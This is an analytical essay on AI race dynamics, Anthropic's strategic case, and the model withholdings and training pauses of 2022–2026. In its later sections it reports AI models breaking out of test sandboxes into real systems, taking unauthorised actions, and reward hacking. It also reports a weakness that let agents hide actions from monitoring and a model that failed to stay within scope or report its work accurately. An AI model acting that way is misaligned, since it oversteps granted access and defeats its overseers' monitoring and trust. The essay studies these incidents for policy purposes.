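In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive on AI risk. He expected Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to face enormous incentives to accelerate, and he was troubled that the statement did not discuss them. He thought that if Anthropic was going to resist those incentives, it should explain how. He also asked why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

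Amodei told early investors that Anthropic could build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost. Its funding has since grown much larger, and by mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and early investor, had expected "a very interesting research lab". He told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, but that it was now a very large, normal one.

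### What a third developer does to the risk

Gan uses his model of the race from the previous section to work out the effect of changing the number of developers. The developers are identical, and each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. The hurdle is again how much good a month's delay must do before a racing developer will accept it.

| Developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
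|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

A third developer raises the hurdle because each developer now counts a third of the hazard it adds instead of half, and has two rivals to take the prize from instead of one. The prize's share of what the industry stands to gain falls from 60% to 50%, because the newcomer brings a business that keeps its value whether or not it wins. This lowers the hurdle, but doubling the number of rivals has a larger effect.

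Gan assumes that, at any given level of capability research, the total danger from the industry does not depend on the number of developers. The increase from 53% to 75% therefore comes entirely from all the developers going faster. It does not include any danger from adding another set of powerful models that could go wrong.

He also tries the opposite assumption, that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Adding developers then has a weaker effect on speed. His formula gives hurdles of about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth developer would make the others slightly less hasty. The total risk still rises with each developer added, up to five, because there are more sources of danger.

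Now suppose the third developer joins because it hopes to make the others safer. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% before it joins and rises to 75% if it behaves just like the other two. If it persuades everyone, itself included, to double safety research from 5% of computing power to 10%, the chance is 67.5%. To roughly cancel the effect of its own entry, it has to get all three developers to raise that share fivefold, to 25%, which brings the chance down to 53.6%.

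Even that outcome is unrealistic, because the three developers would use all their remaining computing power for capability research and have none left to serve customers.

Better safety research could achieve the same thing with less computing power. In the model, using five times as much computing power for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, since some learning happens without dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. If the newcomer instead discovered methods that made everyone's safety research 1.5 times as productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 59%. If the methods doubled productivity, it would fall to 44%, well below the chance with two developers. This is the best case for Anthropic's original plan, in which a small group with access to strong models would find better methods and publish them. It works only if the methods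 are that good and the rivals use them.

### Who else would have taken the place

The example compares three developers with two, but if Anthropic had not entered, another company might have become the third. In that case, Anthropic's entry did not add a developer to the race, and any improvement in safety was not offset by extra competition.

Gan's figures also give a rough break-even point for cases in between. Suppose the newcomer doubles everyone's safety share, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at 67.5%. Without the newcomer, the chance would have been 75% if an ordinary company had taken its place, and 53% if nobody had. These average out to 67.5% when the probability of replacement is about two-thirds, so joining reduces the expected risk only if replacement is more likely than that. The case for joining therefore depends heavily on Karnofsky's claim that others would fill the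 gap.

There is some evidence that another developer would have taken Anthropic's place. Meta and several Chinese companies became serious developers of language models without needing a safety argument to do it. But most of them did so after Anthropic's founding in 2021, and some may have been responding to the excitement that OpenAI and Anthropic helped create. Their arrival shows that plenty of money and ambition was available by then, but not that someone would have replaced Anthropic in 2021 or been as good at building models.

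It also makes a difference when a developer joins. In Gan's main results, going from two developers to three adds 22 percentage points of risk, and going from three to four adds six. A fifth adds nothing, because four developers are already devoting as much computing power to capability research as the model allows. On these figures, joining early could have done considerable harm even though leaving a crowded field now would do little good. Critics who think Anthropic should never have existed, and defenders who think it would be pointless for it to quit, could both be right. (The fifth developer is harmless only because the others have reached the limit. If each developer brings its own danger, the fifth still adds to the total.)

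The model also leaves out competition for resources. Each new developer arrives with its own computing power, whereas real developers compete for chips, researchers and investors' money. A strong newcomer could make it harder for rivals to raise capital by lowering their expected profits. It could equally convince investors to put far more money into AI. Gan notes that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), who do hold the industry's total resources fixed, find that splitting those resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

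Perhaps the largest omission in Gan's model is any difference between developers. The case for Anthropic is that it differs from the rest, because its models are less likely to go wrong, it shares what it learns, or it supports laws that its rivals oppose. The table shows how large a difference a newcomer would have to make, but not whether Anthropic makes it.

### Critics, and Amodei's reply

The critics who take the danger most seriously tend to find this argument the least convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a careful developer winning the race would not prevent the disaster, and another developer joining the race would only make it happen sooner.

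Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Amodei's January 2026 essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the essay was a mild point in Anthropic's favour and agreed with its stance on chip exports. But he wrote that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" by saying that others would go ahead regardless. He was disappointed that Amodei described such a serious danger but offered only a slight moderation of the pace, and did not discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. About eight months after this response, Amodei called on the industry to pace itself.

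Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who noticed that the burden of proof had moved. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though safety might prove nearly impossible, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. This turned a lack of evidence from a reason for caution into a reason to carry on.

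How much good a careful developer can do depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In 2023, Anthropic described three possibilities. If it is easy, the company's efforts matter less, because others would probably have managed anyway. If it is hard but achievable, good research on frontier models could decide the outcome. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic saw its role as proving this to the world and helping to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Most of the case for joining therefore rests on the second possibility. In the third, joining helps only if the company recognises the situation in time and says so, even though doing so would hurt its business.

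In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25% and says Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. He accepts that the company adds to the danger in some ways, and disagrees with his critics about its net effect. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also knows things about Anthropic's research and its dealings with rivals that his critics don't.

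Neither side can check the other's estimate, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Even a perfect record of that alternative history would not settle the dispute, which is about the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. If no catastrophe occurs, the risk could still have been 5% or 50%, and Anthropic could have raised or lowered it.

Evidence could answer some parts of the question. A rival's internal records could show that it brought a release forward because of Claude, and investors could say where else they would have put their money. Together with proof that rivals had copied Anthropic's safety methods, this would show how much Anthropic had sped up the race and how much safer it had made the others. Anyone comparing the two effects would still have to judge how dangerous it is to lose a month and how much the better methods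 reduce that danger. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree strongly about this.

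## How much time a leader gains by slowing down alone

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without falling behind them. It doesn't need anyone's agreement to do this, but the time it can gain is limited.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning its nearest rival would need L months at its usual speed to reach the leader's present position. The leader then cuts its own speed by a fraction d, while the rival keeps its usual speed. The lead shrinks by d months every month, so the rival catches up after L/d months. In that time the leader makes (1 − d)L/d months of progress, which is L months less than the L/d it would have made at full speed.

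If a leader with a two-month lead slows to half speed, its rival catches up after four months. The leader has then spent four months on two months' worth of progress, so it has gained two months. It would gain the same two months if it stopped completely, when the rival would catch up after two months, or if it slowed to nine-tenths of full speed, when it would stay ahead for 20. The leader can choose how long a period to spread the extra time over, but the total always equals its lead.

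### How long the leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

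The time a model spends in first place can differ from its developer's lead. When OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini in December 2024, OpenAI stayed in first place, and the two models together kept it there for 194 days. Counting days in first place can also overstate a lead, because a rival may have an equally good model that it hasn't released yet. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the increase is too small to be statistically significant.

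The scores from June 2026 show how much estimates of a lead depend on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scored 161.0. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a difference of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress. Measured by release dates, however, Anthropic took nearly seven weeks to come close to OpenAI's score. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so it is hard to say with confidence that either company was ahead.

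Epoch's index therefore does not support Amodei's claim from that month that Anthropic was far ahead on model quality. He could still have been right about coding or other work that Anthropic's customers pay for, or about its unreleased models, since a general index would miss both.

People who compare the models directly also find them close. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that in March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Arena rates models using a system based on chess ratings. Anthropic led fourth-placed OpenAI by 22 points, so users would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

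The leads over open-weight and Chinese models are longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The gap depends on the skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated the American lead at four to eight months.

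These longer leads don't help an American developer that slows down alone, because its nearest rivals are also American. A reasonable guess is that any of the top American developers in 2026 has a lead of zero to two months over its nearest rival.

### When the rival learns from the leader

A rival that makes much of its progress by copying the leader will slow down when the leader stops, because it runs out of things to copy. The arithmetic leaves this out by treating the rival's speed as independent of the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development halted, China would take about a year to catch up, even though the lead is only four to eight months.

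Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much copying this would require. In the simplest version of his model, the follower advances by a fixed amount each month through its own research, and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. Let u be the ratio of the second kind of progress to the first when the leader halts. The follower's catch-up time is then longer than the original lead by a factor of

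(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

For a six-month lead to last 12 months, this factor has to be 2, so u must be about 3.9, which means the follower would get 80% of its progress from the leader. That share would be 58% if the lead is really eight months and 94% if it is four. Nobody has measured it. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards, so his result shows how the project's estimate could be true but does not confirm it.

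A leader facing such a dependent follower could slow down a great deal without ever being overtaken. In the model, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. With a six-month lead, that minimum is about a fifth of the leader's usual speed.

However, Anthropic's closest rivals have enormous research programmes of their own. Gan also considers a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. This follower starts six months behind but catches a halted leader in 4.4 months, because computing power has grown since the leader covered the same ground. OpenAI and Google are probably closer to this case than to the one that describes China, so even L months may be a slightly optimistic estimate against them.

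### What shortens a lead

A rival can train its model on a better model's outputs (distillation), steal that model's weights, or learn the methods used to train it. Staff who leave also take knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. If so, a developer could spend years building a lead and lose it in one theft. If an American company raced to superhuman AI, China might have it shortly afterwards. The project suggests that a country that slowed its capability research while rushing to improve its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered.

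A single developer can also improve its own security. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it only to 13.5. Better security therefore gives a developer more time to slow down without making anyone go faster, a large advantage over trying to build a lead by training models sooner.

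### One careful developer among three

The developers in Gan's model start even, so one that holds back falls behind immediately. Gan starts with a race between three developers in which capability research takes 50% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, then holds one developer to a lower share and lets the other two respond. The last column compares the resulting reduction in risk with the reduction from a common rule that holds all three to that lower share.

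| Careful developer's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three are held to that level | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The 0.06% in the bottom row is the level the three developers would choose if they acted together. A developer that adopts it alone reduces the risk by 18 percentage points. Most of this large reduction comes from its own slowdown rather than its influence on the other two. Gan assumes that each developer creates a third of the danger, so one that almost stops removes nearly a third of it. If the others had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowing down accounts for only the remaining four points.

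This assumption may overstate the benefit of restraint by a developer like Anthropic. If its models were already less likely to go wrong than its rivals', it was creating less than a third of the danger, so its restraint would remove less.

According to Gan's formulas, restraint this severe would also make the developer finish about four years after its rivals and cut its chance of winning the commercial prize from a third to about 1%. With 10% restraint, its chance of winning would still be about 19%, and its expected payoff would barely change because everyone, including the developer, would be more likely to survive. If that is roughly right, a careful developer could hold back quite a lot without lowering its expected payoff much, as long as its investors valued survival as highly as the model assumes.

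### When rivals slow down too

When one developer holds back, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But with three developers, the race also becomes closer to a contest between the other two. A small head start changes a developer's odds most when those odds are close to even, so the two rivals also have a reason to speed up.

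Gan finds that a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is less. With two developers, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each developer keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's example has three developers and sits exactly on the threshold, so a little restraint has no effect on the rivals, but a lot makes them slow down.

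The more developers there are, the larger the prize has to be before one company's restraint leads the others to slow down. With five American companies at or near the frontier, Anthropic can't assume that its rivals will match a modest slowdown, and they might speed up instead.

### What the extra time can buy

Extra time reduces the danger only if the developer uses it to make its AI models safer. How much safer they become depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out nobody has measured. Gan estimates this productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, assuming that a 12-month pause for safety research would have the same effect.

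On that assumption, a two-month pause with ordinary levels of safety research would reduce the chance from 75% to about 69%. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research during the pause, the chance would fall to about 58%. These figures are for one developer's own models and don't account for rivals. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan infers, the benefit would be roughly half as large.

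A developer that wanted to keep the risk from its final model to about 1% a month would need much longer. Gan calculates that the developer would have to make the model 57 times less dangerous than it would be with no safety research. This would take about 17 months if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. No developer has been 17 months ahead since Epoch's index began.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather the leader slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI models are good enough to do much of the safety research. But knowledge gained early helps protect every later model. If a developer's security is poor, it may also be better to slow down early, while its models are less powerful and so less worth stealing.

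A late slowdown can even increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan looks at a leading country that slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, while a rival continues at full speed. The ceiling reduces the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it delays the leader just as both countries are reaching the most dangerous levels, and the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research, would instead reduce that combined risk to 29%. This last result assumes that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe, for example through a defensive measure. If the leader couldn't do that, the rival's AI would still be dangerous when it arrived.

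### Building a lead in order to spend it

The two months in the first example are a gain compared with the leader continuing at full speed, but not necessarily compared with an industry in which it had never pulled ahead. Some people who worry about AI think a careful developer should get ahead and then use its lead to slow down. If that developer gets two months ahead of where the frontier would have been and then waits two months, dangerous AI arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway, or sooner if its rivals sped up to chase it.

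Even then, the developer gains two months to study a more advanced model before anyone else has one. It can look for faults, test its safety methods and tell the others what to expect. This is worth having if the developer shares what it learns and if its rivals have not moved forward by more than the two months it gave back. A lead gained through better security, or over China through tighter export controls, meets the second condition much more easily than a lead gained by training bigger models sooner.

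One objection is that a leader will not want to use up its lead by slowing down, because the lead brings in customers and investment and becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, a rival two months behind would be only about 60% of the way up the capability scale when the leader reached the top. Every argument for slowing down later rather than now gives the leader a respectable reason to wait, and it may no longer be ahead when it is ready to slow down. The AI Futures Project raises a similar worry about governments that plan to act only once AI can automate software engineering. They might change their minds, or AI might pass that point before they agree it has been reached.

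Anthropic's public statements give little indication of how much time a leader would gain by slowing down alone. Amodei's most specific plan for using a lead, which he described to ChinaTalk, would use about a quarter of a lead over China for safety. A developer that used the same share of a seven-week lead would slow down for about 12 days.

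## Models withheld and training paused, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back a finished model or stopped training at least once, so the arithmetic can be compared with real cases. For each case, it helps to know what the developer held back, for how long, what it gave up, what its rivals did in the meantime, and what prompted the decision. The prompt matters because a developer that stops after its own accident may not be following another developer's example.

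A developer that keeps a finished model off the market can still use it internally, including to build the next one, so withholding a model limits who can use the technology but doesn't necessarily slow its advance. Pausing training does slow the developer's own progress.

### The first Claude

At CFR's March 2025 event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed its first public model by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that the company was unsure how safe the model would be, and that it was also unsure whether it wanted to start a race. This was just before ChatGPT, and he thought Anthropic could arguably have seized that moment itself.

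The interviewer had just told him that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's mission as marketing, so he had good reason to pick a flattering example. Anthropic's 2023 statement supports part of the story by describing the company's use of an unreleased Claude for safety research, but that account also comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude postponed the consumer race by two or three months at most. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and would otherwise have released it around September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. If the public would not have taken to Claude the way it took to ChatGPT, the delay postponed nothing. There is also no sign that OpenAI waited because Anthropic was waiting.

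Amodei said the decision had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. The commercial loss is plausible, since ChatGPT's early start won it users who still return out of habit. Amodei has since said that he prefers selling to businesses. If Anthropic already had that preference, it lost less by missing the consumer boom than a company that had hoped to lead it would have.

No accident or alarming test result seems to have prompted this delay, which makes it the purest example of unilateral restraint among these cases. It also had the least visible effect on anyone else.

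### Mythos Preview and how soon a rival matched it

In early April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more within private companies.

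Independent tests suggest that the concern was more than publicity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed them in three of ten attempts.

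Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equally good. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the results do show that Anthropic was the only developer with this ability for a few weeks at most. OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, the same month Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. Anthropic put its own model at this level, Claude Fable 5, on general sale in June. Anthropic's decision therefore did not keep such models off the market for long. Both companies add safeguards against cyber abuse to the models they sell to everyone, so ordinary customers did not get quite what the institute tested.

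The main purpose of the restriction, though, was to give defenders the model first. Once a browser's developers have repaired a flaw, it stays repaired whichever company releases the next strong model, so a few weeks' head start can help even if it doesn't slow anybody down. How much it helped depends on how many of those flaws the owners repaired in time, which Amodei's totals do not show. In terms of his April 2025 essay, the restriction was an attempt to change the order in which people got access to the technology, and it succeeded for a short time.

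Amodei also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. It probably did, but the timing may have reduced the loss. He told Chang that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by 80 over a year, whereas Anthropic had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold. Chang asked him about reports of strained servers and customers running out of usage. A company that can barely serve its existing customers loses less by withholding a model, because it would have struggled to supply everyone who wanted it. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power and said that a company with enough demand can get more within a month or two.

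By November Anthropic was selling restricted access as a regular product. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November at the same price. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified, or to business customers through its security product. Anthropic now earns money from both versions, so restricting access this way costs it much less than withholding did in April. It also withholds less, because anyone can buy the model with the additional safeguards.

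### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. Each task has its own environment, such as a simulated computer, and a way to score the result. The table includes GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that OpenAI decided not to release.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | What set it off |
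|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month, from April | Staff could not check new environments fast enough |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by mid-August | A break-in by its own models in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in, and signs that its next model could be dangerous |
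| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for most of the training; the tests had restarted by 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its models during outside tests |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model that reached the internet |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor came out on 17 November | Poor results in internal tests |

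Anthropic's April freeze came before any of the publicised incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. Some environments allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. In February, Anthropic had already thrown away three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after they were fixed. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, even though its customers could switch to a competitor.

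In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not find out about the Hugging Face break-in for a week, according to a later Fortune report (2026). Anthropic then investigated its own tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside organisation's test environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests.

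OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which its own rules require the strictest precautions. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had stronger safeguards. It was ready to begin a limited release in early September, less than four weeks after the paper.

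None of the summer pauses stopped all of a company's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how smaller training runs continued while the largest was paused, and Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk environments. When it was preparing to release Astra, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

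OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has given no total. It does say that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models during research. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power for this work, it could do about a sixth less of it. Over a year, it would lose two months' worth of work, much more than in a two-week pause. OpenAI can buy more computing power, so the real delay is probably smaller, but permanent safeguards may slow a developer more than the pause in which it installed them.

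In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use restarted on 1 October.

### What the pauses were good for

A pause makes models safer only if the developer fixes something, and both companies found things to fix. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and cut off its models' internet access before resuming training.

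Nobody outside the company has confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

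Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems to score well on its task. Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly in the same simulations. This suggests that removing faulty environments, which was much of the work of the April freeze, is important. But Anthropic concentrated the faulty environments in this experiment, so it does not show how much safer an ordinary training run became when staff removed or repaired a tenth of the environments. Some faulty environments still got through after the freeze, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic thinks such faults may have contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

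### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to follow Astra quickly with an improved version. In late September, Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the release, expected in October, after internal tests found safety and alignment problems. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Releasing a model with this fault would have been awkward because models had already gone beyond the limits of their tests that summer.

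On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its customers got a better flagship between two and a half and seven weeks later than the planned October release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and it made the announcement days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A short wait for a better model looks more like ordinary quality control than a sacrifice, though OpenAI could not have been sure in September that the wait would be short.

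The successor was also more capable in ways that worry safety researchers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is in OpenAI's "critical" category for cybersecurity and is the company's first public model in the "high" category for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Shelving one model kept a fault away from the public for a while, but OpenAI did not give up the capabilities it had been pursuing.

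### What everyone released in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with the July incidents. According to press reports, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash on 21 August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Meta may not have been moving as fast as it could, since Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

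These dates show that the pauses did not stop the rest of the industry. If anybody sped up to take advantage, the effect would appear only in later releases, because a model that comes out in August has usually been in training for months.

OpenAI also kept releasing models during its own 11-day pause. Its list of releases dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. The company had paused the training of its most capable models, not the sale of finished ones, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

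By November there was little outward sign that anyone had slowed down. TecAdmin counts new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, with a model from Alibaba in between. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by a fifth, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. All of this might have happened some weeks earlier without the pauses. But each training pause with a known length was shorter than the roughly two months by which the strongest American developer might lead its nearest rival, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a company could hold back for longer.

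### What made them stop

No regulator seems to have ordered any of this. When OpenAI slowed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). However, a bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to always be able to slow down or switch off their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by advanced models as a reason to pass it that year. A bill has no legal force until it becomes law, but it gives a company that hopes to avoid a harsh law a reason to show that it can stop by itself.

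Concern about liability may have influenced the August pauses more than either company admits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might consider suing. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike legal risks that nobody can quantify. This is a guess about motives, as neither company mentioned lawsuits when explaining its pauses. But companies seldom volunteer such a reason, so the omission is only weak evidence against the guess.

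There is better evidence for fear. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. OpenAI's leaders put it a little differently, stressing that the company's new measures were part of a wider tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

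OpenAI's decisions about the two Astra models partly support that account. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI slowed its development because of a test result and an earlier commitment to do so. OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But it might have judged the same results less strictly without the incidents, and there is no way to separate the influence of the incidents from that of the tests.

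OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic, because its first pause ended before Anthropic published a detailed account of its April freeze on 31 August. In mid-August, Anthropic appeared to be the less cautious of the two. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with a 186-page Anthropic report, which concluded that the company would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described it as the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. Amodei did not publicly call for the whole industry to slow down until 12 September, as Cheng reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026).

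The clearest influence between the two companies that summer was OpenAI's on Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its July investigation of its own tests. It also says that OpenAI's account of how its models escaped showed the need to strengthen the test environments themselves, since Anthropic had mostly relied on configuring them correctly. Anthropic later used details OpenAI had published to build the simulations for its experiment on cheating, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them.

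## Whether rivals copy safety practices

Anthropic investigated its own tests because OpenAI disclosed a break-in, so one developer can change how another behaves. Amodei's theory of influence depends on this happening regularly, without an accident to prompt it, and usually with Anthropic in the lead. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that this race to the top involves both rewards and penalties.

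Practices can spread through attraction, when a company sees a rival do something impressive and wants to do it too. Amodei said this happens between him and Hassabis, whom he has known for 15 years and often swaps safety ideas with. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Anthropic is now trying to do something in biology as well. He said interpretability research spread the other way, from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. But AlphaFold is a scientific tool rather than a safety practice, so attraction can spread anything researchers find impressive, including ways to make models more capable.

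Once enough developers have adopted a safety practice, a company that refuses looks bad beside them, which puts pressure on it to follow. Amodei's argument depends more on this pressure than on attraction, because pressure is supposed to work on the companies he doesn't trust. Big Technology describes Anthropic's early mission as building leading models, adopting safe practices to pressure others to follow, and publishing most of what it learned.

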